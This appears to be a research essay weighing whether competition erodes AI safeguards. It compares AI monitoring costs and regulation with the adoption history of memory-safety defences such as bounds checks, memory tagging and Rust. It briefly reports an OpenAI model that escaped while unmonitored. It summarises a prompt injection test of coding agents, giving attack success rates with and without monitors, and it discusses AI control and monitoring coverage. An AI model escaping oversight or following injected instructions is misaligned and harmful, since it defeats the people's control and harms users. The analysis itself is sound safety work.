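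The percentage applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. If that were a third of all its computing, the total overhead would be about 6.7%. With computing capacity that doubles every year, the monitor would set the company back by

12 × log₂(1.067) ≈ 1.1 months

If OpenAI's monitoring system covered all of its computing, the delay would be 3.2 months. This figure is an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't said what share the system covers.

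Besides pausing training for two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It also left many Astra workloads paused until they met the new security standard. The company describes the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research". Meanwhile, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, so OpenAI wasn't waiting for its rival to do the same.

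OpenAI had strong reasons of its own, though. As with the training pause, its own systems were at stake. It also hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. So OpenAI may have become more worried about an accident without becoming any more willing to make sacrifices for other people's safety.

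OpenAI's published framework may also have helped to keep the safeguards in place. It commits the company to safeguards, even during development, for models that reach its "Critical" level of danger. OpenAI thought Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks, and concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that it had.

The monitoring requirement was less than four months old in early December. If OpenAI still has it in August 2027 while close rivals have nothing similar, it will be much stronger evidence against the view that developers will give up very little for safety. A lower overhead wouldn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had weakened its monitoring. Anthropic greatly reduced the overhead of its classifiers by redesigning them, and OpenAI may be able to do the same.

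### Safety as a selling point

Competition can also encourage safeguards if customers want them and can tell which agents have them. When Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it tried to show customers the difference by including the July 2026 prompt injection test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs.

Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data, and ran each one ten times per model and setting. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. Without the monitors used in these modes, the rates were 0.09% on average for the latest Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

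OpenAI's monitor stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the Claude models did better without a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one. If the 0.09% bypass average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence about the models. A customer who chose Claude because of it would be rewarding Anthropic for training its models well. That training costs money during development but needn't slow each action.

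These findings call for caution, partly because Anthropic paid for the test, sells the winning product and chose to publish them. Trajectory Labs also tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. The tuning might have helped the attacks against newer Claude models, which probably share some of Opus 4.7's weaknesses. But if Anthropic had since trained its models to resist whatever fooled the older model, they would have looked safer in this test than against new attacks. Trajectory Labs did withhold the scenarios from Anthropic.

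The result for Codex may also be out of date. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on July 17, and Anthropic acknowledges that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the announcement on August 7. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out safeguards in the companies' own browser products. GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on browser tasks.

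Ten runs of the same scenario are also less informative than ten different scenarios. OpenAI's 5.83% corresponds to 42 successes, which could have come from as few as five of the 72 scenarios. The published comparison doesn't report how many legitimate tasks each agent finished or how often its monitor wrongly blocked it. A customer needs those figures to know how much the extra security reduces the agent's usefulness.

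The value of the difference depends on how often an agent meets an attack. If this happens once in 10,000 tasks and a successful attack costs $50,000, a success rate of 5.83% means an expected loss of 29 cents per task, so a customer should pay up to that much more per task for an agent that always resists. If attacks occur once in a million tasks, the difference is worth about a third of a cent. Few customers could estimate the frequency of attacks well enough to choose between these prices.

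### Business customers and insurers

Companies that buy agents for their staff have more reason to want safeguards than individual employees do, because the employee puts up with the interruptions while the employer bears most of the loss if an agent deletes a database. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer relies on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands.

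Anthropic also lets administrators choose their organisation's default mode or turn auto mode off. Features like these suggest that large customers want control over how their staff use agents, just as Claude Cowork customers wanted to monitor the agent with their security software. But auto mode also saves time, so its popularity doesn't show that businesses would buy a safer agent that finished less work.

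An insurer could help customers who can't judge the risk themselves. A single company usually runs too few tasks to tell an agent that has an accident once in 10,000 tasks from one that has accidents twice as often. An insurer covering a million tasks with each agent could easily tell them apart, because it would expect 100 accidents from the first and 200 from the second.

The insurer could then charge less for the safer agent. In the earlier example, a monitor costs $2 per task and saves the customer $4 in expected losses. If an insurer covered those losses, it could cut its premium by $3 per task for agents with the monitor. After the customer paid for the monitor, both would be $1 per task better off. This is an argument about what insurers could do, not evidence that they do it. It also applies only to losses that the policy covers and that happen often enough for insurers to count them,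 which excludes most catastrophes.

### Rules that apply to every developer

A law can change a developer's decision about a safeguard by making its rivals pay for one too. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 per task and reduces its own expected losses by $2.50. If it adopts the safeguard alone, it also loses $3 per task in profits to cheaper competitors, so it refuses. If every competitor has to adopt the safeguard, the developer avoids that $3 loss and gains 50 cents per task. It might support a law requiring a safeguard it would not adopt alone.

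California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on large AI developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the main duties.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
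| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These requirements make every covered developer pay for documents, reports and, in Illinois, audits, but they don't require a monitor with 20% overhead or a dual-model design. A law that makes a company follow its published framework still lets the company decide how much to promise. Anthropic's 2023 policy and its 2026 replacement were both safety frameworks, but only the older one contained a firm commitment to pause. Such a law could even discourage companies from making ambitious promises, since they would be legally bound to keep them.

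OpenAI and Anthropic also keep some of their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal compliance, while its Preparedness Framework can include practices that go further than the law. Anthropic addresses SB 53's specific definitions in other documents. This separation makes sense because legal definitions of catastrophic risk don't always match the companies' own. But it means that the most expensive voluntary safeguards may be in a document that the company can rewrite when competition gets tougher.

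New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue. Such a fine may be enough to get a company to publish a document, but it would do little to enforce a safeguard costing hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, unless the bad publicity also drove away customers.

Illinois's audits could have more effect, since a company may find it harder to neglect a safeguard that an outsider will inspect. They are also likely to favour safeguards that are easier to check. In Redwood Research's essay on safety budgets, Shlegeris argues that outsiders can check AI control more reliably than alignment. AI control means measures such as monitoring and restricted access that are meant to work even if the model has bad intentions. An auditor could test a monitor with simulated attacks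 but would find it much harder to confirm that a model's intentions are good.

### Agreements between rivals

Developers could also agree on limits among themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can fall behind its competitors, and says its own pause weakens its competitive position.

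The proposal doesn't specify where the thresholds would be or what a developer would have to do to pass them. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

The choice of capability measure affects which companies have to pay for safeguards first. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning can make an agent more capable without improving its perplexity score, a company that relied on it could keep advancing without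 reaching a perplexity threshold. A company that progressed mainly by training models to predict text would reach the threshold sooner and have to pay for the safeguards before its competitor did.

Any agreement among competitors to hold back a product also carries legal risk, because antitrust law is meant to stop companies from agreeing to compete less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development. Public statements in favour of the same policy aren't necessarily an agreement, but the suit gives the companies another legal risk to consider before they coordinate.

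Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The legal risk probably depends on what the companies agree to. Sharing a method for detecting prompt injection makes safeguards cheaper for all of them and gives customers little reason to object. An agreement to delay more capable models, or to add the same safety charge to every bill, would look much more like a cartel. So companies may find it easier to cooperate on safeguards that are already cheap than to share the cost of expensive ones.

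### Signs of erosion

The most direct evidence for the race argument would be a developer removing a safeguard soon after a rival released an agent without it. But timing alone could be misleading. If a rival releases a new model every month, nearly half of all days fall within two weeks after a release, so even a company that ignored its rivals would often seem to be reacting to them.

The evidence would be stronger if the developer removed the safeguard without replacing it and its agents then missed more attacks. If OpenAI used its competitor clause, it would have to announce the change, which would make the reason much clearer. Quieter changes to what a safeguard covers also matter. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stricter ASL-3 security standard, it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats the standard had to cover. The company explained that those insiders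 had little effect on the risks in question. It didn't mention competitors in that explanation, so a narrower safeguard isn't always a sign of competitive pressure.

Changes in staffing are harder to interpret. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if OpenAI did disband the team, it expanded its monitoring the following month, so the number or names of its safety teams may be a poor guide to how much it spends on safety.

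A growing gap between safeguards on internal and public agents would be more worrying because customers wouldn't see it. A company could keep strong safeguards on the agents it sells but run its own research agents with fewer checks to work faster. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every training run or every use of a model with tools. Anthropic says auto mode is the default for Claude Code inside the company, which is reassuring about coding but doesn't show how it supervises models in training.

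Outsiders recently gained a better way to check whether competition leads developers to drop safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes arrangements for talking to employees and publishing findings. The assessors could report what share of its tool-using agents OpenAI monitors, with separate figures for research, internal use and customers. If the share stayed at 100% for customers but fell from 90% to 60% in research after a rival pulled ahead, competition would be the first explanation to investigate.

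## Which memory protections were adopted, and at what overhead

The rule of thumb that developers rarely adopt defences with more than about 10% overhead comes from research on memory errors, a kind of programming mistake that attackers have exploited for decades. Researchers have invented many defences against these attacks, most of which slow programs down. Software companies' choices among them show that the companies are very reluctant to give up speed for security, but the evidence that 10% is the limit is much weaker.

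### Writing past the end of an array

An array is a row of values stored side by side in memory. Suppose a payment program written in C keeps ten invoice amounts in an array and a supplier's account number next to it:

```c
int amounts[10];
int account;

amounts[position] = value;
```

C numbers the ten places from 0 to 9. If `position` is 10, the program writes just past the end of the array, possibly over the account number. An attacker who can choose both the position and the value could redirect a payment. Reading past the end can leak a password. A related error is to keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, when other data may already be stored there.

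Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust check the position before each access, while C and C++ leave that check to the programmer. The C and C++ standards treat an out-of-bounds write as "undefined behaviour", so the compiler doesn't have to detect or prevent it. Skipping the check saves time, but a single mistake can let an attacker in. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) attributes 40% of the memory-safety exploits found in real attacks over a decade to out-of-bounds access.

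### The 2013 survey

Szekeres, Payer and colleagues reviewed 30 years of proposed defences in *SoK* (2013) and concluded that techniques with more than roughly 10% overhead tend not to be widely adopted in production software. Some people in industry put the limit at an average of 5%, and the rules of a Microsoft contest for new defences reflected that view.

The table shows some of the protections they compared. A pointer is a stored memory address, and a return address tells the program where to continue when a function ends.

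| Protection | How it works | Average overhead | Highest overhead | In use in 2013? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | Place a random value before the return address and check that it hasn't changed | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Non-executable memory | Stops the processor from running data as code | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Address randomisation | Loads parts of a program at unpredictable addresses | 0% | 0% | Yes |
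| Shadow stack | Keeps a second copy of each return address | 5% | 12% | No |
| Position-independent programs (32-bit) | Extend randomisation to the main program | 10% | 26% | Mostly left off |
| Write Integrity Testing | Limits which objects each pointer can write to | 10% | 25% | No |
| Baggy Bounds | Pads each object so that its limits are quick to look up | 60% | 127% | No |
| SoftBound | Records each pointer's limits and checks them at every use | 67% | 150% | No |

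Every protection in use had an average overhead that rounded to 0%. No protection in the survey's comparison had an overhead between 0% and 5%, so the figures fit a 1% or 4% limit on acceptable overhead as well as they fit a 10% limit. The figures are also rough, because most came from the tools' own developers, who used different machines and test programs.

Programmers accept much larger slowdowns when testing for bugs than in finished software. AddressSanitizer slows programs by 73% and Valgrind's Memcheck makes them about ten times slower, yet Szekeres and colleagues call them perhaps the most widely used tools for detecting memory errors. The slowdown occurs during testing, so it doesn't affect customers. Extra memory use was also much less of an obstacle to adoption than lost speed, even though some protections doubled memory use. The 10% rule therefore applies only to the speed of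 finished software.

### False alarms and rewritten code

Many of the slow protections had other problems. For example, a program protected by SoftBound might pass a pointer to an older library that lacks the protection. If the library makes the pointer refer to a different object, SoftBound's record still has the limits of the first object. The next time the program uses the pointer, SoftBound may raise a false alarm and stop the program even though it was working correctly. Szekeres and colleagues consider such failures unacceptable in production.

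Two other systems, CCured and Cyclone, required programmers to annotate their source code. According to the survey, most industry experts found this impractical. A company with millions of lines of old code would have to pay people to revise it before gaining any protection.

Seven of the ten unused protections in the survey's comparison had trouble working with existing compiled code. Szekeres and colleagues say such problems, not speed, prevented the adoption of Write Integrity Testing and an early system that checked where a program could jump. They considered the two systems' overheads, 10% and 16%, fairly low.

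Speed could have been the main obstacle in the three remaining cases. One is the shadow stack, but researchers measured its 5% overhead on a prototype they built to estimate it, so the figure doesn't show that companies rejected a finished product. Another is Baggy Bounds, which had a 60% overhead and still missed some errors, including the use of freed memory.

Position-independent programs give the clearest evidence that overhead limits adoption. Most Linux distributions already randomised the addresses of shared libraries, which added almost no overhead. Doing the same for the main program on 32-bit computers slowed it by 10% on average, and most distributions left this off. The slowdown is the most likely reason, since they had already accepted randomisation for libraries.

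### Bounds checks for 0.30%

C++ programmers often store arrays in ready-made containers from the language's standard library. Google uses a version of this library called libc++, which has a hardened mode that checks that a position is inside the container before the program accesses it. Google turned this mode on in the Chrome browser in 2022 and later made it the default for the servers behind products such as Search, Gmail and YouTube. The checks reduce performance by an average of 0.30%.

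Google introduced the checks in stages. It first turned them on in tests, where they exposed hundreds of bugs. It then gave developers time to fix problems in pre-production systems before extending the checks to live services over several months. Engineers also removed one unnecessary check, which lowered the overhead from 0.35% to 0.30%.

The checks have uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 each year. Fixing the bugs improved reliability as well as security, reducing crashes from invalid memory access by 30%. Google doesn't say whether the savings covered the cost of the extra computing. The 0.30% overhead is still substantial at Google's scale, since in a fleet of a million servers it would take up the capacity of 3,000.

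Overhead can also be high in a few cases even when the average is low. In *Poll*, Sutter quotes Google's final count, in which five services opted out entirely because of reliability or performance concerns and the security team bypassed individual checks in only seven places. The small number of exceptions helps explain why the C++ committee included a hardened library in C++26, which it completed in March 2026.

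The checks add little overhead, partly because they cover less than SoftBound does. They don't protect the plain array in the payment program or stop a program from using memory it has already released. Compilers can also remove redundant checks. For example, if a loop visits only positions 0 to 9 of a ten-item container, the compiler may be able to prove that every access is in bounds.

Chandler Carruth, an engineer Google thanks in its post, has said that he overestimated how much bounds checks slow programs down. If even C++ experts made this mistake, some companies may have rejected protections because of slowdowns they never measured. But compilers have improved, so an estimate that is too high today could have been right years ago.

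### The measured cost of memory tagging

Szekeres and colleagues left new processor features out of their review because they thought it unrealistic to expect any. But Arm, whose processor designs most phones use, published its Memory Tagging Extension in 2019. The extension marks each 16-byte piece of memory with one of 16 tags and puts the same tag in the pointer to that memory. If a program uses a pointer to reach memory with a different tag, the processor detects the error.

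An incorrect memory access has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the tag, so the processor catches about 94% of such errors. It can check the tag before the access takes effect or report a mismatch later. Reporting later is usually faster but gives an attacker a brief opportunity to do damage.

*ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (Noh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the slowdown on Google's Pixel 8 phone and on AmpereOne, a server processor that supports only immediate checks. The table gives results for 12 standard test programs.

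| Processor core | Average, delayed checks | Average, immediate checks | Slowest program, immediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 8, fastest | 8% | 56% | 564% |
| Pixel 8, middle | 18% | 23% | 83% |
| Pixel 8, low-power | 8% | 14% | 32% |
| AmpereOne | Not available | 10% | 43% |

The same protection's overhead can therefore be above or below a 10% limit, depending on the core and the setting. On the Pixel's fastest core, the average overhead is 56%, or about 36% with one program excluded. On a newer set of tests, immediate checks added 3% overhead on AmpereOne and 2% on Apple's M5, although one program on the M5 ran 29% slower.

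Some of this overhead comes from fixable faults. The Pixel's fastest core makes each write wait for the previous write's tag check, but its middle core does not. Ampere confirmed a different fault in its processor and said it had fixed the problem in the next generation. On the AmpereOne server, tagging slowed the database program Memcached by up to 40%, mainly because Linux caused unnecessary checks. After Noh and colleagues changed Linux, the slowdown was about 5%.

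### The same hardware with different defaults

Apple built memory tagging into the iPhone 17 and keeps immediate tag checks on for the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes about five years of work on the processor and operating system. The company set aside processor area, speed and memory for the feature, and uses tags mainly for small pieces of memory that its other defences can't protect individually.

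Leaving large pieces of memory untagged probably saves a lot of time. When Noh and colleagues did this on the M5, the slowdown in the worst test fell from 29% to 8%. Apple reports a minimal effect on the phone's performance. It also says that the spyware it wants to stop targets very few people, so most customers will never face the attacks this protects against. Much of the burden fell on Apple's engineering and chip design, which customers notice less than a slow phone.

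Google has adopted memory tagging more cautiously. The Pixel 8 supported it at launch in October 2023, but the GrapheneOS project, which develops a security-focused version of Android, reports that Google never turned it on by default in its own version. Google's Advanced Protection Mode, which users have to turn on, applies tagging to a few processes. GrapheneOS began using tagging throughout its system the month the phone launched.

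GrapheneOS and Google were working with the same hardware, so the overhead of memory tagging can't fully explain their different decisions. People who install GrapheneOS have already chosen security over some convenience, while Google has to satisfy everyone who buys the phone. GrapheneOS also lets users turn tagging off for apps that don't work with it.

Google's *MTE configuration* warns that memory tagging significantly affects kernel performance, and that many people consider the kernel's code too poor for a setting that crashes the system whenever it finds an error. Tagging can crash a phone over a genuine bug that had never caused trouble before, which is as inconvenient for the owner as a crash caused by a false alarm.

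Users may also notice less slowdown than benchmarks measure. Brand (2023), a researcher on Google's Project Zero security team, ran a Pixel 8 with immediate checks on and noticed no slowdown in everyday apps. This is one person's experience, but it is plausible because a phone spends much of its time waiting for the user or the network.

Google's Pixel 11 launched in August 2026 without working support for memory tagging. Privacy Guides' *Pixel 11 Has Hardware MTE Support, "May Still Be Usable" for GrapheneOS* (2026) reports that in September, GrapheneOS guessed that Google had removed hardware to save money and then disabled tagging because it had become too slow. GrapheneOS did not have enough evidence to blame speed.

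*GrapheneOS 支援 Pixel 11 的條件* (2026) reports that by November GrapheneOS had tested memory tagging and found its performance acceptable and close to that of earlier Pixels. As of mid-November, Google had not publicly explained why the Pixel 11 lacked support. Google's December update then enabled tagging on the phone, according to *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support* (Keverenge, 2026).

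### Meltdown and Spectre

Companies accepted higher overhead to protect against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that researchers revealed in January 2018. Both involve speculative execution, in which a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain that can reveal secrets such as passwords.

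Operating-system developers responded to Meltdown by separating the kernel's memory more strictly from that of ordinary programs. This slows every system call, and some programs that make many calls lost more than 10% of their speed. The developers still turned the defence on by default on affected processors. Linux later added a single setting that turns off many such defences, and some administrators use it on machines where they trust all the software.

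Even in the emergency, however, some fixes were too slow to adopt. One form of Spectre, variant 1, tricks a processor into guessing wrongly at a branch, where a program chooses between two paths. When Apple introduced its tagging system, it said that no consumer operating system had solved this problem because general fixes had a "prohibitive CPU cost". Apple developed a narrower defence that makes the flaw much harder to exploit and uses almost no processor time.

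An emergency can change how much overhead is worth accepting. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on computing and could lose $5 million in a breach that a defence would prevent. If the chance of that breach is 1% a year, the defence is worth $50,000 a year, or a 5% overhead. If a newly published flaw raises the chance to 10%, the defence is worth $500,000, or a 50% overhead, even though the company's attitude to risk hasn't changed. By the same reasoning, it can make sense to turn the defence off if the danger later seems to fade.

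### Is there a limit, and is it near 10%?

The 10% rule says that there is a limit on overhead, that it is around 10%, and that companies reject protections because they exceed it. There is good evidence for a limit in the sense that companies rarely slow down all their customers' software much for security in normal times. But the evidence doesn't support a single limit for everyone. For example, GrapheneOS turned on memory tagging that Google left off on the same phone, and programmers use testing tools that make software run at a small fraction of its normal speed.

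The figure of 10% is less certain. Hardened libc++ has an overhead of 0.30%, and tagging has an overhead of about 2% on the M5, so neither shows that companies will accept 8% or 9%. Apart from position-independent programs, the best evidence that 10% is too much comes from the Firefox browser. Firefox runs the code that reads XML, a common data format, in a sandbox. If an attacker hijacked that code, it could change data after the browser had checked it, unless Firefox copied the data out before the check. Mozilla's engineers found that copying everything slowed XML reading by 10%, which Noh and colleagues describe as too slow to deploy.

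Both cases suggest that 10% overhead is often too much, but they don't show that 5% is acceptable. The limit for protections that are on by default could easily be lower. A better estimate would need data on several protections that add between 1% and 10% overhead, work with existing code and cause few false alarms.

The third claim, that overhead causes rejection, is the hardest to test. In *Memory Safe C/C++*, Regehr lists several reasons companies might not use memory-safety tools. The slowdown might cost more than the attacks it prevents. It might cost less but still put companies off because they pay for it immediately, while the losses from attacks come later. The tools might crash or raise false alarms, or companies might simply be used to unsafe software. The Linux and Firefox decisions fit either of the explanations based on slowdown, while SoftBound's problems fit the one about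 crashes and false alarms.

The decision to adopt a protection can also lower its overhead, because companies work hardest to speed up the protections they already intend to use. Google removed an unnecessary check from libc++, and Apple designed its processor and operating system around memory tagging. A researcher who compared only the final overheads would therefore overestimate how much low overhead had influenced the decision.

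Future Pixels could help show why Google hasn't turned memory tagging on for everyone. If its next processors fix the slow writes and Google then enables tagging for all users, speed was probably the main obstacle. If Google leaves tagging off even with an average overhead of 2%, crashes, code quality or inertia are more likely explanations.

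## How memory-safe languages spread, and what carries over to agents

Memory-safe languages prevent most memory errors instead of making them harder to exploit. They spread early in business software, where they also saved programmers work. Operating system developers began to adopt them only recently, and Google's Android is the best-documented case.

### Why Java stopped at the operating system

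Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995, and it soon became popular for business applications. Early Java programs often ran several times slower than C programs, an overhead far above the 10% rule of thumb for memory protections. Companies accepted the slowdown because memory safety came with other features they wanted. The same program could run on different kinds of computer, and programmers no longer had to release memory by hand.

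Java releases memory with a garbage collector, which finds data the program can no longer reach and frees the space. The collector uses processor time and memory, and early ones stopped the whole program while they worked. A pause of a tenth of a second hardly matters in a program that prints invoices, but a kernel may have to respond to a network card or a microphone much sooner than that. A kernel also needs exact control over where data sits in memory.

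Android shows the resulting split. Its apps are mostly written in Java or the related language Kotlin, while the system underneath long relied on C and C++. Old C and C++ code made the split hard to undo. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) lists other obstacles to rewriting such systems: worries about speed, the cost of certifying new code, and dependence on existing libraries.

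### How Rust does without a collector

Rust gives every piece of data one owner, and the compiler adds the instructions that release the memory when the owner is finished with it. Suppose a payment program hands an invoice to a function that files it away:

```rust
let invoice = read_invoice();
archive(invoice);                 // archive now owns the invoice
println!("{}", invoice.amount);   // the compiler rejects this line
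```

The `archive` function frees the invoice's memory when it finishes, so the last line would use freed memory. A C compiler would usually accept the equivalent program. Rust's compiler rejects it, and the programmer has to lend the invoice to `archive` instead of giving it away. Because the compiler checks this before the program runs, Rust doesn't need a garbage collector. Rust still checks array indexes while the program runs.

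Sarnacki (2026) points out in *Memory Safety Absolutists* that the compiler also rejects some safe programs. For such cases, and for work such as controlling hardware, programmers can mark a block of code `unsafe` and take responsibility for it. Sarnacki also describes Fil-C, a compiler that makes existing C and C++ code stop at an invalid memory access. Companies don't have to rewrite their code to use it, but it brings back the garbage collector.

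### Android's new code

The Android team started moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. If the number of other vulnerabilities had stayed the same, the drop from 76% to 24% would mean 90% fewer memory-safety flaws.

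Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. The strategy worked anyway because flaws are concentrated in new code. People find and fix them over time, so the fraction left after t years is roughly

e^(−t/λ)

where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. With a lifetime of 2.5 years, about what Google has seen in Android and Chromium, 13.5% of the flaws remain after five years. Five-year-old code then has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Lifetimes from a wider study of open-source software give a smaller factor of 3.4.

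Older code has fewer flaws left to remove, so rewriting it is a poor use of engineers' time. Suppose a team can write 100,000 lines of Rust a year, and new C++ contains 100 flaws per 100,000 lines. Using Rust for new features avoids about 100 flaws, while replacing five-year-old C++ removes about 14 and gives customers nothing new. In Google's simulation of a growing codebase, the number of flaws dropped substantially even though the amount of memory-unsafe code kept growing.

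We can't attribute the whole decline to Rust. Google's figures also cover Java and Kotlin, and the company was making its C and C++ code safer over the same period. There is also no version of Android whose developers kept writing C++ to compare against.

More surprisingly, Rust saved engineers work. Among medium and large changes, Google withdrew Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in code review and needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size. Vander Stoep compared only changes by Android platform developers, many of whom write in both languages.

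Engineers didn't choose the language at random, so some of the difference may come from the projects rather than the language. A new Rust component is probably easier to change than a C++ component that has grown for 15 years. But the share of Rust changes that were withdrawn kept falling as more of the team's code moved to Rust, which counts against the idea that the early users were simply better engineers.

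Under the earlier adoption rule, Rust is a safeguard whose gain g may exceed its cost c. Comparing Rust with C++ is also fairer than comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3, because these engineers would otherwise have used C++. But Google had to pay for training, tools and ways to connect Rust with its existing code before it saw the benefit. Vander Stoep suspects that reviews got faster between 2023 and 2024 because the team had gained expertise.

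A strong guarantee can also make another safeguard unnecessary. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, used to run its QR code generator in a sandbox. After the team rewrote the generator in Rust and removed the sandbox, it ran 20 times faster.

### One near-miss in five million lines

Google estimates that Android's Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code. C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 such flaws per million lines. For Rust, Vander Stoep counts one in roughly five million lines, or 0.2 per million. Google fixed that flaw, an out-of-bounds access, before any public release.

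Those figures give a ratio of 5,000, so Google's claim allows some margin. But a rate based on a single flaw is imprecise. If flaws turn up at random, finding one is consistent with a true rate as high as 1.1 per million lines, which would lower the ratio to about 900.

The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If flaws go unfound for 2.5 years on average, only a third of those in year-old code would have been found. If all the Rust code were a year old, correcting for both problems could lower the ratio to as little as 300.

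Even that calculation assumes that people search for vulnerabilities as hard in Rust code as in C++. Attackers have studied Android's C and C++ for many years, and some of that code may predate modern testing tools. A fairer comparison would use Rust and C++ code that the same teams wrote in the same year and tested equally hard. The exact multiple is therefore doubtful, but only a very large bias could erase a difference of several hundredfold.

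### Guidance with a deadline

Google made its decision about five years before the US government set a deadline. In October 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI asked software makers to publish a memory safety roadmap by January 1, 2026. A roadmap explains which parts of a product the company will make safe first, such as code that handles network traffic or encryption. The agencies' original document allowed for hardware protections as well as safe languages.

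The revised version of CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) keeps essentially the same deadline. It calls starting a new product line for critical infrastructure in C or C++ "dangerous" where a safe language is readily available. But it imposes no legal requirement, and it exempts products from the roadmap if their makers have announced that support will end before 2030. The agencies also acknowledge that moving to a safe language takes significant time and money. In June 2025, CISA (2025) announced another guide, written with the National Security Agency, on the obstacles to adoption and ways to overcome them.

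It is hard to tell how many companies complied, because as of May 2026 CISA had published no overall count of roadmaps. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) reports that 367 organisations had signed CISA's broader Secure by Design pledge, but the pledge is voluntary and has seven goals. A company can sign it without publishing a roadmap, and even a company that publishes one may not change much code. The state AI laws on published safety frameworks have a similar weakness.

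Old systems have only partly adopted memory-safe languages. In September 2026, a Microsoft engineer wrote in the Rust Foundation's *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft* that Rust was now among the company's best-supported internal languages, but that C++ still dominated. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) puts Rust at 0.39% of the Linux kernel's code and reports that Microsoft has no plan to rewrite all of Windows. However, new drivers for some parts of Linux must now be written in Rust.

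Companies often start with the code most exposed to attackers. In April 2026, Google announced a Rust component that reads replies from DNS, the internet's address system, in the Pixel 10's modem, as BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* reports. This resembles Gooen's concentrated safety tax, since Google pays to replace a small part of the modem's software where a mistake would be especially dangerous.

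### The falling price of a rewrite

Dan Wallach runs a program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that aims to translate C into Rust automatically. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 per line. At that price, a company would leave almost all of its old code alone.

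AI agents have made some rewrites far cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer, and Bun kept crashing and leaking memory. With about 64 copies running at a time, Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. At list prices, the work cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line.

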